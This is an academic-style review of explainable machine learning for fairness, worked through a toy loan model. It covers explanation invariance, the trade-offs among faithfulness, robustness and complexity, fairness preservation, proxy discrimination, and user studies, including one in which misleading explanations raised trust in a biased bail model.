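Explanation invariance depends on which features count as relevant, and choosing them is a moral decision. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, a feature is relevant to lending if it reflects the ability to repay, the law permits its use, and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Popoola and Sheppard include income, credit score and length of employment, and usually exclude home address, educational institution and some occupations. But discrimination can lower people's incomes, and raising children can shorten their employment, so somebody has to decide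 whether a bank may count these differences against an applicant.

A statistical rule can't settle which features are fair to use. To build their fair networks, Wang and colleagues kept only features whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10. They raised the limit to 0.20 for the COMPAS and law-school data because those features were more strongly correlated with race. The higher limit let them train a model, but it did not make the features any fairer.

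The list can also determine the result. If the district counts as relevant, the model that deducts 1.5 points for living there passes, because people with the same income, debt and district get the same explanation. If income does not count as relevant, even the model that uses only income and debt can fail.

This is a serious objection, but it applies to any rule that like cases should be treated alike. Demographic parity also involves a choice, since it allows no feature to justify a gap in approval rates. Explanation invariance at least requires auditors to write their list down, and they could report results for more than one list. They could also survey the public about which features a model may fairly use, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did in 2018. Wang and colleagues object that such surveys are expensive and that different populations may give different answers. Such differences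 seem a good reason to state whose judgement the list reflects, since a correlation limit would only hide them.

### Passing by leaving out the attribute

An explanation can also satisfy the condition by omitting the protected attribute. If the bank tells both declined applicants only that income contributed −2 and debt −1, their explanations are identical, but the applicant in group 1 never learns about the 1.5 points that came from the protected attribute.

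Explanation invariance is informative only if the explanations are faithful and everyone is compared with the same reference. The shortened list is not faithful, because it adds up to −3 while the first applicant's score is 4.5 points below the reference, and anyone who can see the score will notice that something is missing. But the bank could also hide the 1.5 points by choosing a reference from each applicant's own group, and both lists would then correctly add up to −3.

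Even a low attribution for the protected attribute is weak evidence that a model is fair, because proxies can carry the same information. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Dimanov and colleagues altered models until the protected attribute received almost no importance, yet the models' outcomes remained unfair. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations made from a model's outputs alone cannot certify that its reasoning is fair.

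## Whether faithfulness, robustness and low complexity can be had together

A bank might want explanations of its loan decisions that are faithful to the model, similar for similar applicants, and short. Researchers disagree about whether it can have all three. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) argue that improving one property often means giving up some of another. Yeh and colleagues deny that robustness and faithfulness have to conflict, because they found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs could improve both.

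Results from Bhatt and colleagues suggest how both sides can be right. They trained a neural network to predict sepsis from hospital records and scored six explanation methods on it. In the table, faithfulness is their correlation measure for sets of ten features, and sensitivity is maximum sensitivity, for which lower is better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.135 |
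| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.019 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.083 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.077 |
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.006 |

DeepLIFT traces the difference between the outputs for an input and a reference back through the network, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features. Someone who uses plain gradients, gradient × input or Shapley sampling could gain both faithfulness and robustness by switching to integrated gradients. Someone who uses integrated gradients could get more faithfulness from DeepLIFT, but would lose robustness, or more robustness from SHAP, but would lose faithfulness. So whether there is a trade-off depends partly on how good the current explanation is. The ranking is also fragile, since integrated gradients overtook DeepLIFT on faithfulness when Bhatt and colleagues used larger sets of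 features.

Whether an explanation can have all three properties also depends on the model. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that takes in 100 features but only checks whether the first is above a threshold. An explanation that names this one feature is faithful, short and the same for everyone. If the model instead had a separate output for every combination of the 100 features, a faithful explanation would need to include all of them.

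### What a shorter list costs

LIME deals with length by adding a penalty to the quantity it minimises. In a common form, it looks for the linear model g with the lowest value of

error(g) + λ × size(g)

where error(g) is the average squared difference between g and the original model on the altered copies, and size(g) is the number of features with a non-zero weight. The number λ sets how much error an extra feature must remove to earn its place. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the penalty in a general form and used a simple version of it, which is zero for up to K features and infinite for more.

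We can work out the result exactly for the declined loan applicant. There are eight altered copies, one for each way of switching income, debt and group on or off, and we weight them equally. The table gives the best linear model's error for each list length, then the total for three values of λ.

| Features listed | Error | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.4 | Total, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
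| None | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Income | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.21 | **1.51** |
| Income, group | 0.25 | 0.45 | **1.05** | 1.65 |
| Income, group, debt | 0 | **0.30** | 1.20 | 2.10 |

The best list has three features when λ is 0.1, two when it is 0.4 and one when it is 0.7. At 0.7, the applicant doesn't learn that group membership counted. The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases, and no formula determines which λ is right.

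This is a good reason to report the error for every length instead of only for the winning list. A regulator can see from the error column that adding group to the one-item list would remove about 69 percent of the remaining error. A bank that reported only "income" would hide this. The full curve of error against length also lets researchers compare methods at the same length, and Tadesse and colleagues plot such curves. The curve would be no use to an applicant in a letter, but staff could use it to decide how long the letter should be.

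Tadesse and colleagues say that no explanation can be best on faithfulness, robustness, complexity and smoothness (similar values for similar features) at once unless the model is linear. The loan model shows that even a linear model doesn't guarantee such an explanation. Its gradient is the same for every applicant, so faithfulness and robustness don't conflict, but any list of fewer than three features leaves out at least one that the model uses.

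### Noisy and smooth gradient maps

For images, researchers often treat a smooth explanation as a simple one. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) ask why gradient maps look speckled and what is lost when other methods clean them up. They trace much of the speckle to ReLU, a function that many image networks apply at each unit. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a sharp corner at zero. The output of a network with many such corners can change abruptly, sometimes because of a single pixel.

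Their measure of complexity splits a map into waves, from broad patches to pixel-sized speckle, and takes the average frequency, weighted by how strongly each wave is present:

expected frequency = Σ frequency × share of the map's power at that frequency

For faithfulness, they start from the idea that a method such as SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoother stand-in for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and of the stand-in. Since nobody can usually inspect the stand-in, they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency:

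gap ≈ | expected frequency of the plain gradient − expected frequency of the explanation |

They then trained two versions of a network on photographs, one with ReLU and the other with a smooth approximation of it. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU, complexity | ReLU, gap | Rounded, complexity | Rounded, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
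| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, the three methods that lowered complexity by about a quarter all produced a gap of around 0.1. Rounding the ReLU's corner cut the plain gradient's complexity by almost half with no gap. But rounding changes the model, so it can't help explain one already in use. Mehrpanah and colleagues also capped the accuracy at which training stopped, because ReLU networks learn faster, so the comparison doesn't show what a fully trained network would lose from rounding.

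Cleaning up an explanation map can also make it worse on both measures. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, guided backpropagation raised complexity from 0.263 to 0.294 and produced a gap of 0.031. GradCAM had the largest gap on that model, at 0.130.

Shifting a gradient map sideways so that it highlighted the wrong object would leave its expected frequency unchanged, and the estimated gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to position as an advantage, but it makes a small gap weak evidence of faithfulness. Their complexity measure can also conflict with the entropy measure from Bhatt and colleagues. A map with the same value at every pixel has the lowest possible frequency and the highest possible entropy, so it is the simplest map by one measure and the most complex by the other.

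### When averaging helps both faithfulness and robustness

Giving every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly robust but uninformative, so Yeh and colleagues asked how far one can lower sensitivity without approaching that extreme. They lower it by taking a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs. SmoothGrad is the special case in which those explanations are gradients.

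They proved two results. The first is that the maximum sensitivity of the averaged explanation is never higher than the average of the original explanation's sensitivities in the neighbourhood. The second concerns infidelity, the squared error of the explanation's predictions:

infidelity after averaging ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby

C₁ is small if the model's response to the test changes varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the size of the explanations' errors there. C₂ is small if those errors go in opposite directions at different points and cancel out. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so averaging removes at least 37.5 percent of the typical infidelity nearby. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.9, the factor is 1.5, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Yeh and colleagues state the result for C₁ up to 1/√2, but the bound is meaningful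 only for C₁ below 1/4, where the denominator reaches zero.

They tested the idea on 50 images each from collections of handwritten digits, small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). For the last three rows of the table, they multiplied the explanation by the pixel values.

| Images and explanation | Sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
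| Digits, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Yeh and colleagues write that averaging improved both measures every time, but two of the figures in the table didn't change. None got worse, and the gains on the digits were large.

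But the same experiments also show a trade-off. Yeh and colleagues calculated the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity for removing square patches. On ImageNet its infidelity was 0.04, far below the others, but its sensitivity was the highest, at 1.33. This fits the hospital figures, where a mediocre explanation could improve on both counts but the best ones could not.

Tadesse and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' study of image classifiers as evidence that lower sensitivity reduces faithfulness. In that study, ordinary classifiers produce unstable gradient maps because the classifiers are unstable. If SmoothGrad makes these maps look as stable as those of classifiers trained to withstand noise, users may wrongly conclude that the ordinary classifiers are equally stable.

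Changing the model can again improve both faithfulness and robustness. Yeh and colleagues show that a model's curvature, or how fast its gradient changes, limits both the sensitivity and the infidelity of the gradient. For the digits, training a network to withstand small changes lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Changing the model may reduce its accuracy, though, as it did for the specially trained classifiers that Bansal and colleagues tested.

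### The size of the change

A model with one feature shows why these findings don't contradict each other. Let its output be

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

The output rises steadily with x, with small waves on top. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which is 6 at x = 0 and swings between 6 and −4. The slope goes from one extreme to the other when x changes by only 0.063, so the gradient is a very unstable explanation. Averaged over a full wave, which is 0.126 wide, the slope is 1 everywhere.

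Both slopes claim to describe what happens when x increases from 0. The table compares their predictions with the actual change in output.

| Step in x | Actual change | Predicted by slope 6 | Predicted by slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

For steps below about 0.038, the gradient is more accurate than the averaged slope, so making the explanation more robust makes it less faithful. For larger steps, the averaged slope is both more accurate and more robust. Whether faithfulness and robustness conflict therefore depends on the size of the change the explanation is meant to cover.

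The theorem fits this pattern. For a step of 0.5, the gradients at neighbouring points overshoot and undershoot by similar amounts, so their errors almost cancel and C₂ is close to zero. For a step of 0.001, the model's responses vary between neighbouring points as much as the gradients do, so C₁ is close to 1 and the theorem doesn't apply.

Much of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about what counts as faithful. Yeh and colleagues tested explanations with large changes, such as removing a patch of a photograph or darkening the whole image almost to black. In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that matches the gradient, which correctly describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. By that definition the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, so averaging can lower its faithfulness but not raise it.

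Yeh and colleagues give an example with two features in which the gradient gives no weight to one of them. The output rises like a staircase, depending on the first feature in some strips and the second in others. At the point (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second feature doesn't matter. But raising the second feature by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. The averaged gradient, close to (0.5, 0.5), correctly predicts this rise.

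The averaged slope would be the better guide for an applicant who asks about a pay rise, because that is a large change in income. Someone who suspects a rounding error in a recorded income needs the gradient, because a tiny change might be enough to alter the decision.

### Setting the balance directly

Most explanation methods give users no direct control over the balance between these properties. SmoothGrad has a noise setting, but Tadesse and colleagues found that increasing the noise doesn't always trade faithfulness for robustness, contrary to what users tend to assume. They tested this on simple functions of three features, comparing explanations across a grid of a million points.

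For x³, more noise made the explanations less faithful and no more robust. The slope is 3x², and averaging it over inputs with random noise of standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every slope rises by the same amount, so the differences between points don't change. For eˣ, more noise made the explanations both less faithful and less robust. Averaging multiplies every slope by e^(δ²/2), or about 1.65 when δ is 1, which adds error and increases the differences between points.

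Their alternative is to choose the attributions themselves to minimise a weighted sum:

λ_F × unfaithfulness + λ_R × instability + λ_C × complexity

Unfaithfulness is the squared distance between the explanations and the gradients, instability is the squared difference between the explanations of different inputs, and complexity is the total size of the attributions. Suppose an explanation covers only two inputs to the wavy model, x = 0 and x = 0.063, where the slopes are 6 and −4. With all the weight on faithfulness, the attributions equal these slopes. With equal weights on faithfulness and robustness, they are 2.67 and −0.67. As the share of the weight on robustness approaches 100%, both attributions approach 1.

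On most of the functions that Tadesse and colleagues tested, only the new method covered the whole range of best compromises. One rival combines explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad, so its results are limited by what those two methods produce. Another uses a random search, which found good compromises on some functions but didn't let the user control which ones it returned. The comparison favours the new method, because that method directly minimises the quantities used to score it. The new method also needs the model's gradients and runs slowly for some combinations of properties. The version for inputs not known in advance, which a bank would need, covers faithfulness, robustness and smoothness but not complexity.

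A compromise can be precise without being useful. In the two-input example, the slope of 2.67 at x = 0 predicts a change of 1.33 for a step of 0.5, but the output changes by only 0.49. For a step of 0.001, it predicts less than half the real change. It is right only for a step of about 0.046, a size nobody needs explained. If a bank's auditors care about tiny changes and its applicants care about large ones, the bank would do better to calculate two explanations than to give everyone the compromise.

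### Combining several explanations

Bhatt and colleagues instead combined existing explanations. To make SHAP more robust, they explained each case with an average of the SHAP values of its nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compare this to a doctor drawing on past patients to understand a new one. The table gives their results for plain SHAP, then for this weighted average.

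| Data | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Complexity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16, 0.07 | 0.68, 0.52 | 1.94, 1.93 |
| Iris flowers | 0.22, 0.13 | 1.20, 1.18 | 1.36, 1.24 |
| Hospital records | 0.47, 0.31 | 0.83, 0.72 | 2.33, 2.61 |

Average sensitivity fell by a third or more on every dataset. Complexity fell slightly on the two datasets with few features but rose by 12 percent on the hospital records, probably because different patients have different important features and the average includes all of them.

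One would expect averaging to make the explanations less faithful, but Bhatt and colleagues don't report the faithfulness of these averages. Suppose half of the declined loan applicant's neighbours belong to group 0 and all the neighbours count equally. The average contribution of group membership is then −0.75, although the model subtracted 1.5 from this applicant's score.

They also averaged different methods' explanations of the same case, and proved that the error of the average is never larger than the average error of the methods. This doesn't support their conclusion that combining explanations does better than using one alone, because a single method can have a smaller error than the combination. For example, averaging the true loan list (−2, −1, −1.5) with the false list (−3, −1.5, 0) gives (−2.5, −1.25, −0.75). The average is half as wrong as the false list, but anyone who already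 had the true list would be worse off using it.

Combining explanation methods lowered complexity modestly. For one handwritten digit, the simplest single explanation had an entropy of 3.688, and the best search for a combination reduced this to 3.208.

### Matching the explanation to the task

If no explanation is best at everything, somebody has to choose the balance. Nofshin and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from the reader's task, and they tested this with three tasks:

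- Forbidden features: did the model use a feature that it should not have used?
- Counterfactual simulation: if one measurement changes, will the model's output go up or down?
- Forward simulation: what will the model output for this case?

For each case they made four kinds of explanation, all as faithful as their limits allowed. The first had no limits, the second had to be short, the third had to be the same for every case, and the fourth had to be both short and the same for every case.

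Nofshin and colleagues began with simulated users, each a decision tree at most two levels deep that learned the task from ten worked examples. Some trees used only the two largest attributions, to imitate people with little time. The researchers ran 18 combinations of task, model and user, found differences between the explanations in ten of them, and tested four with real people. They recruited 287 participants and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant used one kind of explanation to answer 30 questions about imaginary aliens, like those in the study by Lage and colleagues.

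| Task | Best in simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust clearly beat only the short explanations |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and short, about equal | Faithful beat the short and robust ones |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Short | No clear differences |

Seven of the 17 differences found in simulation reappeared among the participants, and none was reversed. Among the higher-scoring half of participants, 13 reappeared, including an advantage for robust explanations over the other three kinds in counterfactual simulation. But Nofshin and colleagues chose that half by its scores on the same questions, which removed the low scorers who made the results noisy. It also left only about five people for each kind of explanation, down from about ten. The result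 for time pressure is also unclear. The researchers report that short explanations beat faithful ones, but their figures for all participants show no significant difference.

The model in the counterfactual task had a steady trend with waves on top, like the sine example. The faithful explanations followed the waves and the robust ones followed the trend, which people needed to predict the effect of a larger change. The robust explanations were also identical for every case, and some participants ignored them and worked out the trend from the ten examples instead, which may be another reason the robust explanations did well. The other groups could have done the same but did so less often.

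Nofshin and colleagues picked models that they knew would force a trade-off, so we can't infer from their study how often the choice matters for models in use. The result for forbidden features is the firmest, and it applies directly to the loan model. An auditor who checks whether the model uses group membership needs a faithful explanation, even if it is long.

The lender should therefore not set the balance alone when an explanation is meant to check the lender. With λ at 0.7, the bank's explanation contained nothing false but left out group membership. A regulator could instead name the tasks an explanation must support, and ask the bank to report the error at each explanation length and the size of change its explanations cover.

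### Computed scores and human judgement

A better score doesn't always help the person reading the explanation. Yeh and colleagues showed 16 people pictures of a bird or a frog, each with a caption beside it. One classifier relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and people had to tell from an explanation which classifier it described.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
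|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for their measure. But guessing would give 50 percent, so the improvement from 0.55 to 0.35 did not clearly help anyone. The last explanation also had an advantage, because the researchers had optimised it for removing the left or right half of the image, which is what people had to judge.

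Stradiotti and colleagues compared computed scores with human opinion on a larger scale. They trained a model to estimate the chance that a football shot becomes a goal, and explained 1,050 of its predictions with SHAP. People who play and watch football rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and each explanation received five ratings. The researchers dropped the explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, leaving 718. They classed an explanation as poor if its average rating was below 3.

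The researchers then trained their system for spotting poor explanations on these ratings, giving it the attributions and their computed faithfulness and stability. It had a 64 percent chance of ranking a good explanation above a poor one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An adapted version of an earlier method for imitating human ratings reached 53 percent, and the model's confidence in its prediction gave 46 percent. So the computed scores were of little help in predicting human opinion, even when the system also had the attributions and hundreds of ratings to train on, and the most disputed cases were left out.

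The raters judged how well each explanation matched the one they would have given themselves. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that the computed scores are wrong. Designers can use such ratings to learn whether people will accept an explanation. Counting how often auditors catch a forbidden feature, as Nofshin and colleagues did with their participants, would be a better way to find out which balance helps an auditor.

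## Whether a faithful explanation of a biased model is acceptable

An auditor who suspects discrimination wants an explanation to reveal that the loan model subtracts 1.5 points for group membership, but the declined applicant may not welcome a letter that lists her group as a reason for the refusal. Researchers disagree about whether such an explanation is good, partly because they use "fair" to describe the explanation, the model and the decision.

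### The case for accepting it

Subhash and colleagues would count a faithful explanation of a biased model as a success. They argue that when an explanation looks implausible, either it is unfaithful to the model or the model itself is at fault, in which case the explanation has helped somebody find the fault. They therefore deny that plausibility is a useful property of explanations. They say the same of convincingness, because persuading a reader is different from informing one.

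In the loan model, the true list for the applicant is −2 for income, −1 for debt and −1.5 for group, and the false list is −3 for income, −1.5 for debt and 0 for group. A panel scoring the two lists for plausibility would probably rate the false one higher, because most people think a bank should not count group membership. A bank that used such ratings to choose its explanation method would end up with one that hides the discrimination.

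However, a reader who sees −1.5 for group can't tell which of the two faults is responsible. Rudin's imagined surrogate, which attributed a model's predictions to race when the model did not use race, would also have seemed to expose a biased model. An implausible explanation is a good reason to investigate, but it counts against the model only after someone has confirmed that the explanation is faithful.

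Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when developers train a model to have plausible explanations. They trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. The training images also contained a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, which matched the right answer up to 95 percent of the time. Some training methods penalised the classifier when its gradient map highlighted anything other than the clothing.

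These penalties raised the share of importance assigned to the clothing by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer rose by an average of at most 1.6 points. The penalties improved the look of the explanations much more than they changed what the classifier relied on. Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points.

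Some of the original classifiers' explanations were highly faithful because they marked the coloured square. The square looks wrong in an explanation, but a developer needs to see it, as with the −1.5 for group membership. The shortcuts were artificial, so the effect may be larger or smaller for biases that a model learns from real data.

### Fairness preservation

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, turn this line of argument into a requirement. An explanation of a fair model should not raise a false alarm, and an explanation of an unfair model should not make it look harmless. They give one version for groups and one for individuals:

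| M(f) − M(E) | ≤ ε

E(x) − E(x′) ≈ f(x) − f(x′)

In the first, M is a measure of group fairness such as the demographic parity gap, f is the model, E is the surrogate and ε is the tolerated difference. In the second, x′ is the same person with only the group changed.

In the loan model, the applicant's true list adds up to −4.5, and her group 0 counterpart's list adds up to −3. The difference between these totals matches the difference between their scores, so the lists pass the individual test. If the bank left group membership out of the applicant's list, the totals would be equal and the lists would fail.

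The 2021 paper does not specify how to compare two explanations. An auditor would have to compare the separate entries as well as the totals. The false list also adds up to −4.5, so it passes when only its total is compared with that of the counterpart's true list, even though it attributes to income and debt a difference that group membership caused.

The group test is hard to apply to LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each person. Dai and colleagues suggest calculating the parity gap on the altered copies around each person. Nobody knows the true outcomes for these invented cases, which rules out fairness measures that depend on error rates. They then add the mismatch to the quantity that LIME minimises:

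error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × | model's parity gap − surrogate's parity gap |

They tried this on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data and called the results promising, but present it as a way to start a discussion and don't claim it is the best method.

An ordinary explanation can hide a difference in treatment without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gives a positive result to members of group 0 when a certain feature is above 6, and to members of group 1 when it is above 5. If the groups are the same size, a surrogate with one threshold will put it at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. In one illustration, group 0 made up 27 percent of the population, and LIME put the threshold close to the majority's 5. A member of the minority with a value of 5.5 would pass according to the explanation, but the model would refuse them.

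A developer might have set the two thresholds deliberately to make outcomes more equal. The attribution for a protected attribute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why the model uses it. A value of zero doesn't show that the model is unbiased, since the method may have assigned the attribute's influence to a correlated feature. If the developer meant the model to use the attribute to correct a bias, a value of zero might even be worrying.

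### The case against accepting it

In a letter of refusal, unlike in an auditor's report, the bank gives reasons to justify its own decision. If group membership is one of them, the bank is telling the applicant that people like her deserve a lower score, and it is acting on that view. This is just as insulting when the reasons are accurately reported, and she can't change her group to get a better result next time.

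Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) note in *Explaining Models* that early researchers on expert systems distinguished between describing how a system works and justifying what it does. A feature attribution only describes how the model works, but the applicant and the bank's staff may take it for a justification because such letters are normally meant to justify the decision.

The explanation might also make the decision look more legitimate. People are less likely to question a refusal when it comes with a list of contributions, because the list makes it look as if somebody has weighed the evidence. If loan officers come to see the group penalty as one risk factor among others, a faithful explanation will have helped the discrimination continue.

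Finally, the explanation violates invariance. If fairness requires the same reasons for people who are alike, the truth of the reasons is no excuse.

Some of these complaints are about the penalty rather than the letter. If the bank removed group membership from the letter but kept it in the model, the applicant would still lose 1.5 points and also lose the evidence she needs to challenge the decision. The worry about legitimacy is harder to answer this way, because it depends on how people react to true explanations.

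### Four cases on the loan model

To compare the standards, suppose that a fair lender may use income and debt but not group membership. The biased model is the original loan model, and the unbiased model is the same model without the penalty for group membership. The two applicants are the declined applicant and her counterpart in group 0. The biased model's unfaithful explanation leaves out the penalty, and the unbiased model's unfaithful explanation swaps the contributions of income and debt for everyone.

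| Model and explanation | Group 1: income, debt, group | Group 0: income, debt, group | Faithful | Equal quality | Invariant | Preserves fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, faithful | −2, −1, −1.5 | −2, −1, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biased, unfaithful | −2, −1, 0 | −2, −1, 0 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unbiased, faithful | −2, −1, 0 | −2, −1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbiased, unfaithful | −1, −2, 0 | −1, −2, 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

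On every standard, one of the two explanations of the biased model passes and the other fails. The explanation that hides the penalty passes only on invariance, so invariance would be a bad standard to use alone.

No explanation of the biased model can pass all four tests. A faithful explanation has to show the 1.5 points, which makes the two lists different. Keeping the lists the same would mean omitting or misplacing those points. The bank can meet all the standards only by changing the model.

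In the last row, a false explanation passes all three fairness tests because it is equally wrong about everybody and doesn't suggest bias that isn't there. But both applicants would think that debt hurt them more than income did, when the opposite is true. The fairness standards therefore can't replace faithfulness.

Other errors would produce different test results. Suppose the explanation of the unbiased model moved 1.5 points from income to group for the first applicant, giving −0.5, −1 and −1.5. The explanation would falsely indicate discrimination, and it would fail all four tests if the auditor compared the individual entries and not only the totals.

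Equal quality and fairness preservation agree in every row, but Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper treats them as separate questions. An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second, as when the surrogate matched a model on 90 percent of each group but did not show the model's 20-point gap in approval rates.

### Judging the explanation, the model and the decision

Popoola and Sheppard, who proposed explanation invariance, state that a fair explanation does not guarantee a fair model. It also helps to separate the explanation and the model from the decision about a particular person. The table compares the declined applicant with another member of group 1, who has a higher income and no more debt than the reference applicant.

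| Applicant in group 1 | Score | Score without the penalty | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income −1, debt +1 | −4.5 | −3 | Refused either way |
| Income +0.5, debt 0 | −0.5 | +1 | Refused instead of approved |

The model is equally biased against both applicants, and a faithful method explains both scores correctly, but only the second applicant loses a loan because of the bias. Her true list of contributions is +1 for income, 0 for debt and −1.5 for group, so she can see that only her group counted against her. The first applicant was also treated unequally, but removing the group penalty would not get her the loan.

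Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask these questions separately. Someone can call the explanation good because it is true and still say that the bank must stop using the model, or call it unfair because it violates invariance and still accept that it is true. Germino et al. and Wang et al. in effect treat unequal reasons as a fault in the model, since they respond by changing how they train it.

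Under either view, the bank must do more than send an accurate letter. Once it knows about the penalty, it should remove the penalty and score the affected applicants again, which would reverse the second refusal in the table.

People may still disagree about which features a model should be allowed to use, and about when to show explanations if faithful ones lead loan officers to make worse decisions. Experiments can help with the second question.

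### When the explanation names a proxy

A faithful explanation may not reveal a bias that works through a proxy. One version of the loan model penalises applicants from a district where 90 percent of group 1 and 10 percent of group 0 live. A truthful letter would list −1.5 for address. An applicant who doesn't know who lives in the district can't tell from the letter that the penalty affects group 1 far more than group 0.

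The average penalty is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 points in group 1 and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 points in group 0. The difference of 1.2 points is 80% of the explicit penalty for group membership, but the word "group" does not appear in the explanation.

The individual test of fairness preservation also misses this bias because, like Germino and colleagues' measure, it changes only the applicant's group and keeps the address. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares the groups with their actual, different addresses. The bank could report the two groups' averages next to the contribution for address, but it would need to know each applicant's group.

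The data needed to show whether a permitted feature is a proxy for a protected one is often missing. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) used records from Prosper, a lending website. The records did not include gender because US law forbids lenders to consider it in loan decisions, so the researchers had to add an invented gender for each applicant. A rule meant to prevent discrimination can thus leave a lender without the data to check for proxies.

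*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) compares each explanation with a counterpart from another group. In its example, the explanation of a man's good credit rating has a counterpart for a woman with the same rating. The two explanations share the same basic features but can differ in others that the method treats as equivalent for men and women. Deciding which features are equivalent is as much a moral choice as deciding which are relevant to a loan.

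### Whether people notice the bias

Dodge and colleagues asked 160 people on Mechanical Turk to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. They trained one logistic regression on the COMPAS data and another on a version they had processed to reduce racial bias. The weight for being African American was 0.177 in the first model and −0.036 in the second. The models were about equally accurate, at 67.1 and 67.6 percent.

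Each participant saw explanations of one of four kinds:

- Influence: how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- Demographic: what share of people with each characteristic had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: which changes to this defendant's features would change the prediction.
- Case: how similar defendants in the training data had behaved.

The first two describe the model or its data in general, and the other two concern the particular defendant. Everyone rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of them, changing the defendant's race changed the original model's prediction.

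People rated the model trained on the processed data as fairer, and they gave lower ratings to the two cases where race mattered. The gap between those cases and the others was larger when the explanation was about the particular defendant. The sensitivity explanation seemed to work best, probably because it stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

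But it lowered the ratings mainly among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants considered this fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. A true explanation can therefore show people that race made a difference without leading them to object. The distinct effect of the sensitivity explanation became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these opinions, so it needs confirmation.

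General explanations could also increase confidence in the model. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when shown how the features counted overall than when shown similar cases.

Misleading explanations can have a much larger effect. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with 41 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The model predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released, and it explicitly used race and gender. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

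| What the student saw | Race and gender listed | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No, but past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

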